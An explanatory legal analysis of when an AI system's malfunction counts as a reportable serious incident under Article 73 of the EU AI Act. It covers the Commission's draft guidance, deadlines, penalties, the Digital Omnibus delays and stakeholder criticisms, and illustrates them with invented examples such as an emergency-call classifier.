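# Malfunctions as serious incidents under the EU AI Act

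## What does the AI Act require to be reported, by whom and from when?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a few uses, places strict rules on "high-risk" systems and adds transparency rules for things such as chatbots and deepfakes. It places no obligations on other AI systems, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, estimated to be 85% of the total when it was preparing the law.

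Article 73, one of the AI Act's high-risk rules, requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company or body behind it) to report any "serious incident" to a public authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as the first aim, so that authorities can spot dangerous patterns while they are still small, and provider accountability as another. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, changed who receives some of these reports and left some doubt about when the duty begins.

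A malfunction can cause a serious incident, but it is reportable only if it leads to a harm that the Act lists, however severe the malfunction is.

### The definition

Article 3(49), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* reproduces in its amended setting, defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that ..." one of four results:

- (a) someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
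- (b) a disruption, both serious and irreversible, of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of duties that Union law imposes in order to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious damage to property or to the environment.

A reportable event therefore needs a trigger (the incident or malfunctioning), a causal link, and a harm from the list. Article 3 defines neither "incident" nor "malfunctioning". The Commission's draft guidance defines "malfunctioning" roughly as a function not performing as intended or a system falling short of its documented performance, but guidance does not bind courts.

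The link between the malfunction and the harm may be indirect, so a wrong output can count even if a person acted on it before the harm occurred. The harm must actually occur, because "leads to" does not cover near misses. If software that sorts job applications crashes for an afternoon, it has malfunctioned, but the provider must report the crash only if it led to one of the listed harms.

The four harms also have different thresholds. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious. A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, which on a plain reading excludes most outages that engineers can repair. Point (c) has neither qualifier, and it covers a legal event rather than a physical one, namely the breach of a rule that protects fundamental rights, often by the organisation using the system.

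The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, which Article 6 defines in two ways. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Medical devices are the usual example. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk.

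A "provider" develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A software firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer.

### Where the word "malfunctioning" came from

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021, COM(2021) 206, did not mention malfunctions in its definition of a serious incident, then in Article 3(44). The definition covered any incident that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to death, to serious damage to health, property or the environment, or to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The list did not include fundamental rights.

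Fundamental rights appeared instead in the reporting article, then Article 62, which introduced the word "malfunctioning". Providers were to report serious incidents and, as a separate trigger, any malfunctioning "which constitutes a breach of obligations" under Union law protecting fundamental rights. So in 2021 a malfunction was reportable in its own right only if it was itself a breach of those obligations.

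The final text merged the two triggers. It moved "malfunctioning" into the definition of a serious incident, beside "incident", and made the infringement of fundamental-rights obligations one of the four listed harms. This widened the reporting duty. A malfunction can now count as a serious incident if it causes any of the four harms, and a rights infringement can be reportable even if nothing malfunctioned, because an "incident" is also a trigger. A hiring tool that discriminates while working exactly as its designers intended would have been hard to fit under the 2021 wording.

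In another respect, the Act narrowed the duty by dropping the proposal's words "might have led or might lead". For example, if a hospital's triage system ranked a critically ill patient last and a nurse noticed in time, that would arguably have been a serious incident under the proposal. Under the Act, the provider would not have to report it under Article 73 because the malfunction caused no listed harm.

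### The procedure in Article 73

*Article 73*, in the European Commission's consolidated text as at 27 July 2026, requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the Member State where it occurred. These authorities are the national bodies that enforce product rules, and under the Act they also cover AI systems. Two time limits apply to the report. One starts when the provider links the system to the harm, and the other, which is the outer limit, starts when someone becomes aware of the incident.

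| Event | When the report is due | Outer limit after awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident (general rule) | Immediately once the provider establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days |
| Death of a person | Immediately once the provider or deployer establishes a causal relationship, or suspects one | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | Immediately | 2 days |

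"Reasonable likelihood" applies to the link between the AI system and harm that has already occurred, so it does not make near misses reportable. If somebody has been injured and the provider thinks it reasonably likely that its system contributed, the provider must report the incident without waiting for proof. If someone has died, suspicion of a link is enough.

The maximum reporting periods start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This could mean that a software company's reporting period starts when a hospital using its system learns of the incident. The reference to the deployer could also apply only when the deployer has to file the report itself. The first reading is hard on providers, who could lose most of a two-day period before anyone tells them about the incident.

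Article 3(61) defines a "widespread infringement", in outline, as a breach of Union law protecting individuals' interests that harms, or is likely to harm, people collectively in at least two Member States other than the one where it originated or where the responsible company is established. The same breach by one operator in three or more Member States at once also qualifies. The two-day limit is better read as shortening the deadline for reporting a serious incident than as creating a separate duty to report, because it governs "the report referred to in paragraph 1", and paragraph 1 concerns only serious incidents. On this reading, the words "likely to harm" do not require a report before any harm occurs.

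Two days, or even fifteen, may be too short to understand what went wrong, so Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not have to wait for their permission. This matters for software because an engineer who retrains a model to see whether the fault goes away may destroy the only version that shows it.

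The authority must take appropriate measures under the EU's market surveillance regulation within seven days of receiving the report. These can include ordering a withdrawal or recall. If the report concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that enforce those rights, such as equality bodies. It must notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not it has acted.

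### The deployer's part, and the route to the AI Office

Providers often cannot observe their systems in use, so reporting depends heavily on deployers. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer, with the necessary adjustments. Police and other law enforcement deployers do not have to share sensitive operational data.

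Under Article 75(1a), which the Omnibus added, providers of two groups of systems report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the most general AI models, instead of to a national authority. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Omnibus excludes from the first group systems related to Annex I products, critical infrastructure systems, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems of police, border and financial bodies. For example, a company that sold a recruitment tool built on its own general-purpose model would report to the AI Office, while a company that built the same tool on a licensed model would report to a national authority.

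The deadlines are the same on both routes. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority of the Member State where the provider or its legal representative is situated. The harm may have occurred in a different State, and Article 75(1a) contains no express duty to inform that State.

### Penalties

Law firms commonly attach a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover to the high-risk rules. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, for instance, places the obligations of high-risk providers and deployers as a group under Article 99(4). The amounts are correct for that paragraph: artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives the same two figures, with the higher one as the ceiling for companies. (Smaller firms face the lower of the two.)

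Whether a missed report falls under Article 99(4) is less clear. That paragraph lists the provisions it covers, which are Article 16 for providers and the articles on representatives, importers, distributors, deployers, notified bodies and transparency. Article 73 is not on the list, and the Omnibus did not add it. However, Article 16 requires providers to have a quality management system that complies with Article 17, which in turn requires procedures for reporting serious incidents. A provider with no such procedures is therefore exposed to the EUR 15 million tier, but one that has sound procedures and fails to report a single incident can reasonably argue that it is not. It would still face whatever penalty national law provides, since Article 99(1) requires Member States to set penalties for any infringement of the Act.

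Deployers cannot make this argument, because Article 26 is on the list. A deployer that does not report a serious incident therefore falls within the higher tier. Providers supervised by the AI Office cannot make it either, because Article 75c(4), in the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, lets the Office fine the infringement of any applicable provision at the Article 99(4) level, "including those not listed" there. The maximum fine for failing to report the same kind of harm may therefore depend on who built the underlying model.

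### When the duty starts

Article 73 and most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the obligations of providers and deployers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, these sections now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus left on the general date of 2 August 2026.

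Published accounts therefore give different dates. The *Article 73* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, dates the reporting duty from 2 August 2026. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give the two later dates.

The wording of Article 113 supports the earlier date, and so does a practical argument. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, but reporting a death doesn't require a technical standard. The lack of authorities is a better reason to delay reporting. Only a handful of Member States had notified the Commission of their designated contact points when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared, after the Omnibus's publication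 on 24 July 2026.

One argument against the earlier date is that it is unclear whom Article 73 could bind by then. The article applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, but Article 3 does not define "high-risk AI system". Article 6 sets out which systems are high-risk, and it is in the postponed Section 1. This argument alone does not settle the matter, because a provider can arguably read Annex III today and see its own product there.

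The amended Article 111(2) comes much closer to settling the question. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before "the date of application of Chapter III", the Regulation applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. The exemption is from "this Regulation", which includes Article 73. If that date is 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, every high-risk system in use in December 2026 is exempt for now, and no provider has to report yet.

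The word "date" is ambiguous because Chapter III has several. Section 4 has applied since August 2025 and Section 5 since August 2026. If August 2026 were the relevant date, a system launched that autumn would not be exempt. But recital 39 of the Omnibus ties the exemption to systems already on the market before the "relevant provisions" apply, and gives its purpose as allowing providers of high-risk systems enough time, which hardly fits sections that were not postponed. Recital 42 also suggests that the date of the postponed sections is the relevant one. It calls for separate rules for machinery that mirror Article 73, among others, and sets their start at 2 August 2028 to match the high-risk rules and avoid a legal gap.

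The later dates are therefore the better ones to use in practice, although Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026. Even on those dates, the duty does not begin for every high-risk system. Under recital 39, new units of an existing type and model share the exemption for systems already on the market, as long as the design stays the same. An employer could, for example, buy a hiring tool in 2029 that first went on sale in November 2027. If the tool malfunctioned and led to unlawful discrimination, its provider would not have to report it under Article 73. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

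## How does the Commission's draft guidance decide when a malfunction is reportable?

Under the draft guidance, a malfunction is reportable if it caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, a listed harm that meets the draft's severity thresholds. The draft defines "malfunction" so broadly that most cases depend on the causal test and the thresholds.

### The status of the draft

Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that deadline, publishing a draft on 26 September and taking comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

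The Commission does not appear to have published a final version of the guidance by early December 2026. It described the guidance as still "under preparation" in its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, and its Interoperable Europe website gave 2026 as the year for developing it. After the Omnibus was published in July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that the final guidance had not appeared, and Latvijas Banka still lists only the draft.

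The draft is unfinished. Several of its lists end in a bracketed gap, and a sentence on when providers must contact the bodies that certify products breaks off. It also predates the Omnibus, so it does not cover the new reporting route to the AI Office. However, the Omnibus text on EUR-Lex does not change the definition of a serious incident, so the draft still interprets the current wording.

### What counts as a malfunction

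The Act does not define "incident", so the European Commission looks to other EU laws, which generally define incidents by their actual or potential negative consequences. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and it infers from the phrase "incident or malfunctioning" that a malfunction is not an incident. But two paragraphs later it says that the distinction is not strict and that the Act mentions malfunctions separately only to emphasise their importance. A provider therefore does not have to decide whether an event is an incident or a malfunction.

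The draft gives two alternative tests for a malfunction:

- **Intended function:** some function of the system does not perform as intended.
- **Stated performance:** the system falls short of the performance that its provider stated in the technical documentation, for its intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

A recruitment tool fails the intended-function test if a bug makes it ignore one of the qualifications it should check, regardless of the accuracy stated in its documentation. A face-matching system with a documented accuracy of 99% fails the stated-performance test if it achieves only 96% in use, even if engineers can find no bug.

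The Commission's examples of incidents or malfunctions are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary system downtime and unexpected system behaviour. Only the drop in accuracy has to be "significant", so the list, read literally, covers even a single wrong output or a minute offline. This breadth adds little to providers' reporting burden, since no malfunction is reportable without a listed harm.

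The draft's wording may be too narrow to cover systems that do harm while working exactly as their designers intended, since these cases involve neither a malfunction nor an unplanned deviation. Yet one of the Commission's own examples of a serious incident is a risk-scoring tool that infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises some people's insurance premiums, which may be just what it was built to do. The example makes sense only if "incident" also covers harmful events that involve no deviation. That is the better reading, since nothing in Article 3(49) limits the word to deviations.

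### How medical-device law and the OECD use the same words

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines an incident to include "any malfunction or deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device on the market, as well as user errors that result from the device's ergonomic features. The European Commission quotes this definition in a footnote.

Medical-device law also covers near misses. *Adverse incidents*, a page from Croatia's medicines agency, HALMED, quotes the definition of a serious incident as one that led, "might have led or might lead" to harms such as death. If software in an infusion pump sets a dose ten times too high and a pharmacist corrects it before the patient receives any, that can be a serious incident under medical-device law, but an equally dangerous near miss is not one under the AI Act.

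The Commission wants to follow, where possible, the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD calls an event an "AI incident" if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" if the event is only potentially harmful. In those terms, the AI Act requires providers to report certain incidents but no hazards. The OECD also treats a malfunction as one possible cause of an incident, much as Article 3(49) does for a serious incident.

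### The causal test

Under the draft, a malfunction causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without the malfunction. Lawyers call this a "but for" test. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), a law firm's summary, phrases it as "but for the AI system", but the draft's test is what would have happened with the system still in place and only the incident or malfunction removed.

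The two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose a hospital's AI system finds more tumours than the doctors did before, but misses one that is easy to see. The doctors might also have missed it without the system, but without the malfunction the system would have found it and the patient would have been treated earlier. On the draft's wording, the malfunction caused the delay even if the system helps patients on average.

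The European Commission's draft guidance accepts a probable cause as well as a certain one, but it gives two standards of probability in the same bracket. One is that the harm was "reasonably likely" not to have occurred without the malfunction, and the other is that this was "more probable". A 30% chance that the harm would not have occurred might meet the first standard but would fail the second. The first standard has more support in the law, because Article 73(2) requires a report when there is a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link.

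In most of the draft's examples of indirect causation, the system's error leads to harm through a human decision. In one, a system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician relies on the analysis and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient suffers harm. In another, a recruitment system discards well-qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the candidates who remain. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), another law firm's commentary, extends the point to "a downstream process", which would include a second computer system acting on the output. Covering human decisions matters because many high-risk systems only advise people. If a human decision broke the causal chain, the providers of these systems would rarely have anything to report.

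The draft excludes harm from users' "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors", but providers must still report harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a doctor trusts an incorrect analysis presented with high confidence, the error is foreseeable and the provider cannot rely on the exclusion. The provider could rely on it if a clinic used software designed for adult X-rays on animals. The exclusion is harder to apply when a confusing screen leads a user to misread a correct result. Medical-device law expressly covers such ergonomic errors, while the draft leaves the provider to argue about whether the error was foreseeable. Article 3(49) contains no exclusion for user error, so a court could take a stricter view than the Commission.

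### How serious the harm must be

The draft sets a different threshold for each listed harm.

| Listed harm | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | Any death; otherwise, for example, a life-threatening injury, a temporary or permanent impairment of a body function, or a new or longer hospital stay |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | A serious disruption, such as one that threatens lives, that is also irreversible, for example because somebody must rebuild physical infrastructure |
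| Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Significant interference with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on a large scale |
| Serious harm to property | Damage that leaves the property unusable for its intended purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price |
| Serious harm to the environment | No figure; the assessment depends on the environment's earlier condition and on how lasting, extensive and reversible the damage is |

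The threshold for harm to health is fairly low. The Commission adapted it from guidance on medical devices, and it includes harm from which the patient recovers fully. A misclassification that keeps somebody in hospital for an extra night can meet it. A footnote adds that any assessment of seriousness should generally consider the harm's scale, scope and monetary value, but it doesn't explain how monetary value applies to an injury.

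#### Infrastructure and temporary downtime

For disruptions of infrastructure, the requirement of irreversibility excludes far more events than the requirement of seriousness. The European Commission gives "disruption in social and economic activities" as an example of a serious disruption, and a few hours without trains could fit that description. Its indications of irreversibility are much more demanding. They include contaminated soil or water, the destruction of a satellite, the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore, and damage to a power substation that would take years to repair or replace. The substation example shows that an irreversible disruption need not be permanent, though it must be much more than a long outage.

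Temporary downtime is one of the Commission's four examples of an incident or malfunction, but it will rarely meet this test. Suppose software balancing an electricity grid stops for two hours and a city loses power. The disruption may be serious, but it ends when the power returns. The result would be different if the failure also overloaded and destroyed a transformer that takes three years to replace. Unless a sector exemption applied, the outage could also be reportable because of another listed harm, for instance if a patient using a ventilator at home died during it.

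A provider may not know within the two-day deadline whether the damage is irreversible. The Commission wants an initial report in that case, so authorities would probably receive some reports about disruptions that turn out to be reversible.

#### Fundamental rights and the refused loan

For fundamental rights, the Commission treats an infringement as reportable only if it occurs on "a large scale", a condition that Article 3(49) does not contain. It reasons that Article 73 concerns only "serious incidents" and that authorities would otherwise receive reports they do not need to act on. It does not say how many people make "a large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

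The practical argument is reasonable, but the legal one is weak. Article 3(49) defines such an infringement as a serious incident, so the label "serious incident" cannot add a condition. The legislators also included the word "serious" in the other three points but not in this one. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident requires a "serious" violation or breach, so the Commission's reading brings the AI Act closer to it. But a violation can be serious even if it affects only one person, and the OECD's definition does not mention scale.

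If the Commission's reading stands, a single wrongly refused loan will probably not be reportable. Suppose a credit-scoring system wrongly marks one applicant as unreliable and the bank refuses the loan. The Commission uses almost the same case to illustrate indirect causation, so the case meets the causal test. But because a refused loan is not itself a listed harm, the refusal must also infringe an obligation that protects fundamental rights, which an ordinary scoring error may not do, and the interference must be large in scale. Freshfields likewise reads the draft as excluding one-off violations.

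The same refusal could still be the first sign of a reportable infringement. If the provider investigates the complaint and finds that the system marks down everyone from certain neighbourhoods, the case matches one of the Commission's examples. A provider that treats each complaint separately could miss the pattern.

#### The 5% figure for property

Property damage must meet the draft's main test, loss of use, and reach a minimum of 5% of the purchase price. For a machine that cost EUR 200,000, the minimum is EUR 10,000. If an AI system causes EUR 15,000 of damage to the casing but the machine still works, the damage exceeds the minimum but fails the main test. If the system destroys a part worth EUR 6,000 and the machine stops working, the damage meets the main test but falls below the minimum. The draft lists other factors, such as the property's cultural significance and the effect on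 people's livelihoods, but does not explain whether they can outweigh either condition. The purchase price is also a poor measure for property such as a medieval church.

### An example: the emergency-call classifier

In an invented example, a company sells a system that listens to emergency calls and flags the life-threatening ones so that dispatchers can send ambulances to those first. The system is high-risk because Annex III lists systems that classify emergency calls. It is not a medical device, no other reporting regime covers it, and it first went on sale in 2028, after the postponed rules for Annex III systems began to apply.

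According to the technical documentation, the system flags 95% of life-threatening calls (its sensitivity), so it should miss about 50 out of 1,000. After an update, it misses 120, and one of those callers dies while waiting for an ambulance.

The drop in sensitivity to 88%, well short of the stated 95%, is a malfunction. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because if the system still had a sensitivity of 95% and its errors were independent of each other, the number of misses would usually be within about 14 of the expected 50. But the drop is not reportable by itself. If all 120 callers had recovered without serious harm, the company would have had no duty to report under Article 73.

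The death is a listed harm, so the remaining question is whether the malfunction caused it. The answer depends partly on which malfunction the company examines. If it examines the failure to flag this call, it must ask whether an earlier ambulance would probably have saved the caller. If it examines the drop in sensitivity, it must also ask whether the old version would have flagged the call. The old version would have missed about 50 of the 1,000 calls, so it would have caught at least 70 of the 120 that the new version missed. Without more information, the chance that it would have caught this one is therefore at least 58%. The company could get a better answer by running a recording of the call through a copy of the old version, which would not alter the system in use.

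After a death, the provider should not wait for confirmation of a causal link before reporting, because suspicion is enough. The report is due no later than ten days after awareness. Suppose the dispatch centre, as deployer, recognises the link between the malfunction and the death on 1 March 2029 and tells the provider the next day, within the 24 hours that the draft allows. The European Commission's summary of the deadlines counts from the provider's awareness, so the report would be due by 12 March. The wording of Article 73 may instead mean that the period starts with the deployer's awareness, which would make the deadline 11 March.

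The company should also find out what happened to the other 119 callers. If one of them spent longer in hospital because the ambulance came late, that is probably a second serious incident, and the general 15-day reporting limit would apply.

### A fatal error within the stated error rate

Suppose the company never released the update. The system misses 50 of the 1,000 calls, the number expected from its documentation, and one of those 50 callers dies. Under the stated-performance test there is no malfunction, because the system performed as well as the company said it would.

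Under the intended-function test, a missed call could count as either a malfunction or normal operation. The company can argue that it never intended the system to catch every call and that a 5% error rate is part of how it functions, so each of the 50 misses is normal operation. But one can also argue that the system's function is to flag life-threatening calls, and that it failed to do so for the caller who died.

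The draft gives more support to the second view. It lists "misclassifications" as examples without requiring an unusual number of them. The Commission illustrates causation with a patient whom a system wrongly rates as low risk, and does not consider how often the system makes that mistake. The two tests are also alternatives, so a failure under the other test still counts even if the system meets its stated performance.

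The company's view would also give providers a reason to promise lower performance. If the company had documented a sensitivity of 80%, the system could miss 200 of the 1,000 calls and still perform as stated. The 120 misses after the faulty update would then count as normal operation, and the death that followed the update would not involve a malfunction.

If a provider must report every death that it suspects its system's errors caused, the authority may receive many reports about an error rate that the documentation already disclosed. For example, a classifier with a sensitivity of 95% that handles 100,000 life-threatening calls a year will miss about 5,000 of them. But the provider would not have to report the thousands of misses that caused no serious harm, and an early warning system that left out predictable deaths would be hard to justify.

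Even if the miss is not a malfunction, it may be an "incident". In ordinary language, a death after a system failed to flag an emergency call is plainly an incident, and the Commission warns against drawing a strict line between "malfunction" and "incident". The company should therefore report the death. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation, so the company could again argue that it expected about 50 misses, and the draft does not expressly address errors within a stated error rate.

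## What did stakeholders object to in the draft?

Trade associations objected mainly that the draft would lead to too many reports, or to duplicate reports of events that companies already report under other laws. A group of safety researchers objected that the draft would miss serious harm. Some requests on both sides would require amending the AI Act, which guidance cannot do.

The consultation's format limited what respondents could say. The European Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, mostly asked whether respondents agreed with the draft's examples. Those who disagreed usually had 500 characters, about 80 words, to explain why. No question dealt specifically with the definition of a malfunction or the exclusion for user error. Two questions dealt with the requirement that a rights infringement be large in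 scale, but asked only for examples of infringements that do or do not meet it. In *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance*, Pandit (2025) criticised the "extremely short character limit" and published an expanded version of the answers from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), an Irish research group.

### Routine glitches and over-reporting

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for business software companies, wants the Commission to keep "routine glitches or low-risk events" out of the reporting system. BSA argues in a press statement, *EU* (2025), that a duty to report every time a model "hiccups" would make the system noisy, costly and worse at spotting serious incidents. In the summary of its submission, BSA (2025) also asked for a proportionate definition of a serious incident.

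A provider has nothing to report unless a listed harm follows, even though three of the draft's four examples of incidents or malfunctions lack a severity threshold. The European Commission states in the draft that the Act contains no reporting obligations for mere "incidents". The duty that BSA warns against is therefore not in the draft. The questionnaire may have contributed to the misreading, because it quoted the definition of a serious incident and then referred readers to the four examples "for further clarification". Adding one sentence under the examples to repeat that none of them is reportable without a listed harm would solve the problem.

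The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and other firms in wholesale finance, also disagreed with the four examples. In its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), AFME asked the Commission to clarify that an event is not a reportable incident if a company has already reported it under another regime. It did not object that the examples are too broad.

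Providers might still over-report, because they often have to decide whether to report a harm before they know what caused it. The invented emergency-call classifier, for example, misses 5,000 life-threatening calls a year. If 200 of those callers died and an earlier ambulance would have saved 50 of them, the company could not tell at first which 50. A suspected link is enough to make a death reportable, so the company might report all 200. Three quarters of the reports would concern deaths that the system did not cause.

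This kind of over-reporting comes from the Act's low threshold for reporting deaths, so narrower examples of malfunctions would not reduce it. It is also less wasteful than the constant alerts about minor malfunctions that BSA describes, since every report would concern a death after a missed call. The short deadlines add to the number of doubtful reports, although a provider can send an incomplete report first and correct it later. The draft has no procedure for withdrawing a report that turns out to be unnecessary, and adding one would help.

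Providers also have reasons to report too little. They must investigate any incident they report, and a report can lead to a recall. Providers will most likely over-report deaths, which are hard to overlook, and under-report discrimination, which they may not discover unless they look for a pattern. The broad definition of a malfunction also creates extra work, but that work is in checking whether each malfunction harmed anyone rather than in filing reports.

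### Incidents, malfunctions and faults that start elsewhere

DLA Piper counts "incident" and "malfunction" among the uncertain terms that the draft clarifies. That is generous, since the draft barely separates the two.

Before the Act became law, Karathanasis (2024), in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, pointed out that the OECD defines a serious incident as an "event", while other EU digital laws often use "event" for something that could lead to an incident. In a footnote to the draft, the Commission suggests that an event is the occurrence itself and an incident is its concrete result. This distinction fits poorly with the Commission's own examples, because temporary downtime is an occurrence whether or not anything results from it. The best reply is that the choice of label doesn't change the duty to report in practice.

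A more important question is whether a fault that starts outside the system counts as a malfunction *of* the system. AFME submitted two cases that raise this question, although it meant them to show overlaps with employment and data-protection law.

In one case, a fault in a credit-scoring system's data feeds leaves information about a group of clients incomplete, and the system repeatedly misjudges their credit risk. The system has probably fallen short of its stated performance, because its scores are wrong for a whole group. The provider could argue that its software processed the data correctly and that the bank supplied bad data, but missing data is a foreseeable problem for any scoring system.

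In AFME's other case, an update to another company's general-purpose model makes a recruitment tool biased against a group of candidates. The tool malfunctions even though its provider changed nothing. Article 3(49) does not require fault, so the tool's provider would have to report any resulting infringement that met the other conditions. Both cases would make better examples for the final guidance than a single word such as "misclassifications".

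### Indirect causes and user error

AFME found the combination of "likely to be causal" and "indirect causality" confusing without quantitative criteria, and asked for clarification. It did not ask the Commission to exclude indirect causes, which guidance could not have done because the words "directly or indirectly" are in the Act.

The draft is confusing because it does not explain whether the provider should judge the probability of each step in a causal chain or of the whole chain. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a malfunction delayed an ambulance and, if it did, a 60% chance that the delay caused a lasting injury. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that the malfunction caused the injury is 36%. A fixed percentage would suggest a precision that few providers could achieve within days, but the Commission could at least choose one standard of probability and apply it to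 the whole chain.

Safety researchers had the opposite concern. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) describe their submission to the consultation. They object that the draft assumes one system, one failure and one cause, and they want the Commission to recognise that "unexpected system behaviour" can also arise when systems interact. Two of the three work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which focuses on how AI systems interact.

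The draft's causal test can handle many of these cases because it does not require a malfunction to be the only cause. If a harm needed two malfunctions, both count, because preventing either one would have prevented the harm. The test has trouble when either malfunction would have been enough. For example, an employer might put every application through two screening tools from different providers and reject anyone whom either tool rejects. If both tools malfunction and reject the same women because of their gender, those women would still have been rejected had only one tool malfunctioned. On a strict "but for" test, neither malfunction caused the discrimination, so neither provider would have to report it. The Commission could close this gap by also counting any malfunction that would have been sufficient to cause the harm on its own.

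The researchers' examples are less persuasive as criticism of the guidance. They cite pricing algorithms that pushed up German fuel prices by reacting to each other, and the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading erased nearly a trillion dollars in market value within minutes. Annex III lists neither fuel pricing nor securities trading, so wider guidance would not make such events reportable. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also wrote that the guidelines would become legally binding in August 2026, but guidance under Article 73(7) does not bind courts.

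A critic could also object that the exclusion for user error is too generous to providers. Before any authority sees the case, the provider decides whether a user's error was "unexpected". Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe automation bias, in which people may follow an incorrect AI response even when it contradicts what they know. They were writing about misinformation, but the tendency is just as relevant to a nurse or a recruiter. Article 14 of the Act names automation bias, so providers can hardly call errors caused by it unexpected.

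The exclusion is meant to spare providers from answering for uses they could not have foreseen, which is sensible. But it would be safer to require providers to report doubtful cases and explain why they blamed the user.

### "Large scale" and fundamental rights

AFME and BSA want a threshold for infringements of fundamental rights, although the Act does not contain one. BSA's statement refers to events that "seriously infringe" those rights. AFME considers the draft ambiguous because it requires "a large scale" in one place and seems to include single incidents elsewhere. AFME asks for objective criteria and gives the 5% figure for property damage as a model.

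Karathanasis had read the Act differently before the draft existed. Article 3(49) covers an incident that leads to "any" of the four harms, and Karathanasis inferred that the harms are not ranked by severity and that each one requires a notification. On that reading, an infringement that affects one person is already a serious incident, so the Commission has narrowed the law.

The Commission's best defence is that some infringements are too minor to be worth reporting. Union law protecting fundamental rights includes data-protection law, which contains many minor procedural duties. If a malfunction made a bank a day late in answering a customer's request for personal data, the bank would arguably have infringed such a duty. Few people would call that a serious incident, and authorities would gain little from a report of it.

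But a large-scale requirement excludes much more than trivial breaches. If a face-recognition system wrongly matches an innocent person to a suspect, and the police detain that person overnight in breach of EU data-protection rules, this interferes significantly with the person's rights, but not on a large scale. The Commission could keep "significantly" and drop "on a large scale", which would still add a condition to the Act, but a much less restrictive one.

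The narrowing also has its greatest effect where other laws already require incident reports. In many of those cases, providers only have to report infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73. If the Commission sets the threshold for such infringements too high, these providers will have almost nothing to report under that article.

If the condition stays, AFME is right that it needs criteria, but a fixed number of people would work badly. A threshold of 1,000, for example, would exempt a tool that rejected every woman who applied to a small employer. AFME also asked whether the condition applies to deployers. If it does, a widespread problem could go unnoticed. Suppose 300 employers use the same recruitment tool and it unlawfully rejects four women at each, or 1,200 in total. If each employer judges the scale from its own figures, none will inform the provider, which may never learn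 of the problem. Deployers should therefore pass on suspected infringements whatever their number, and the provider should assess the scale.

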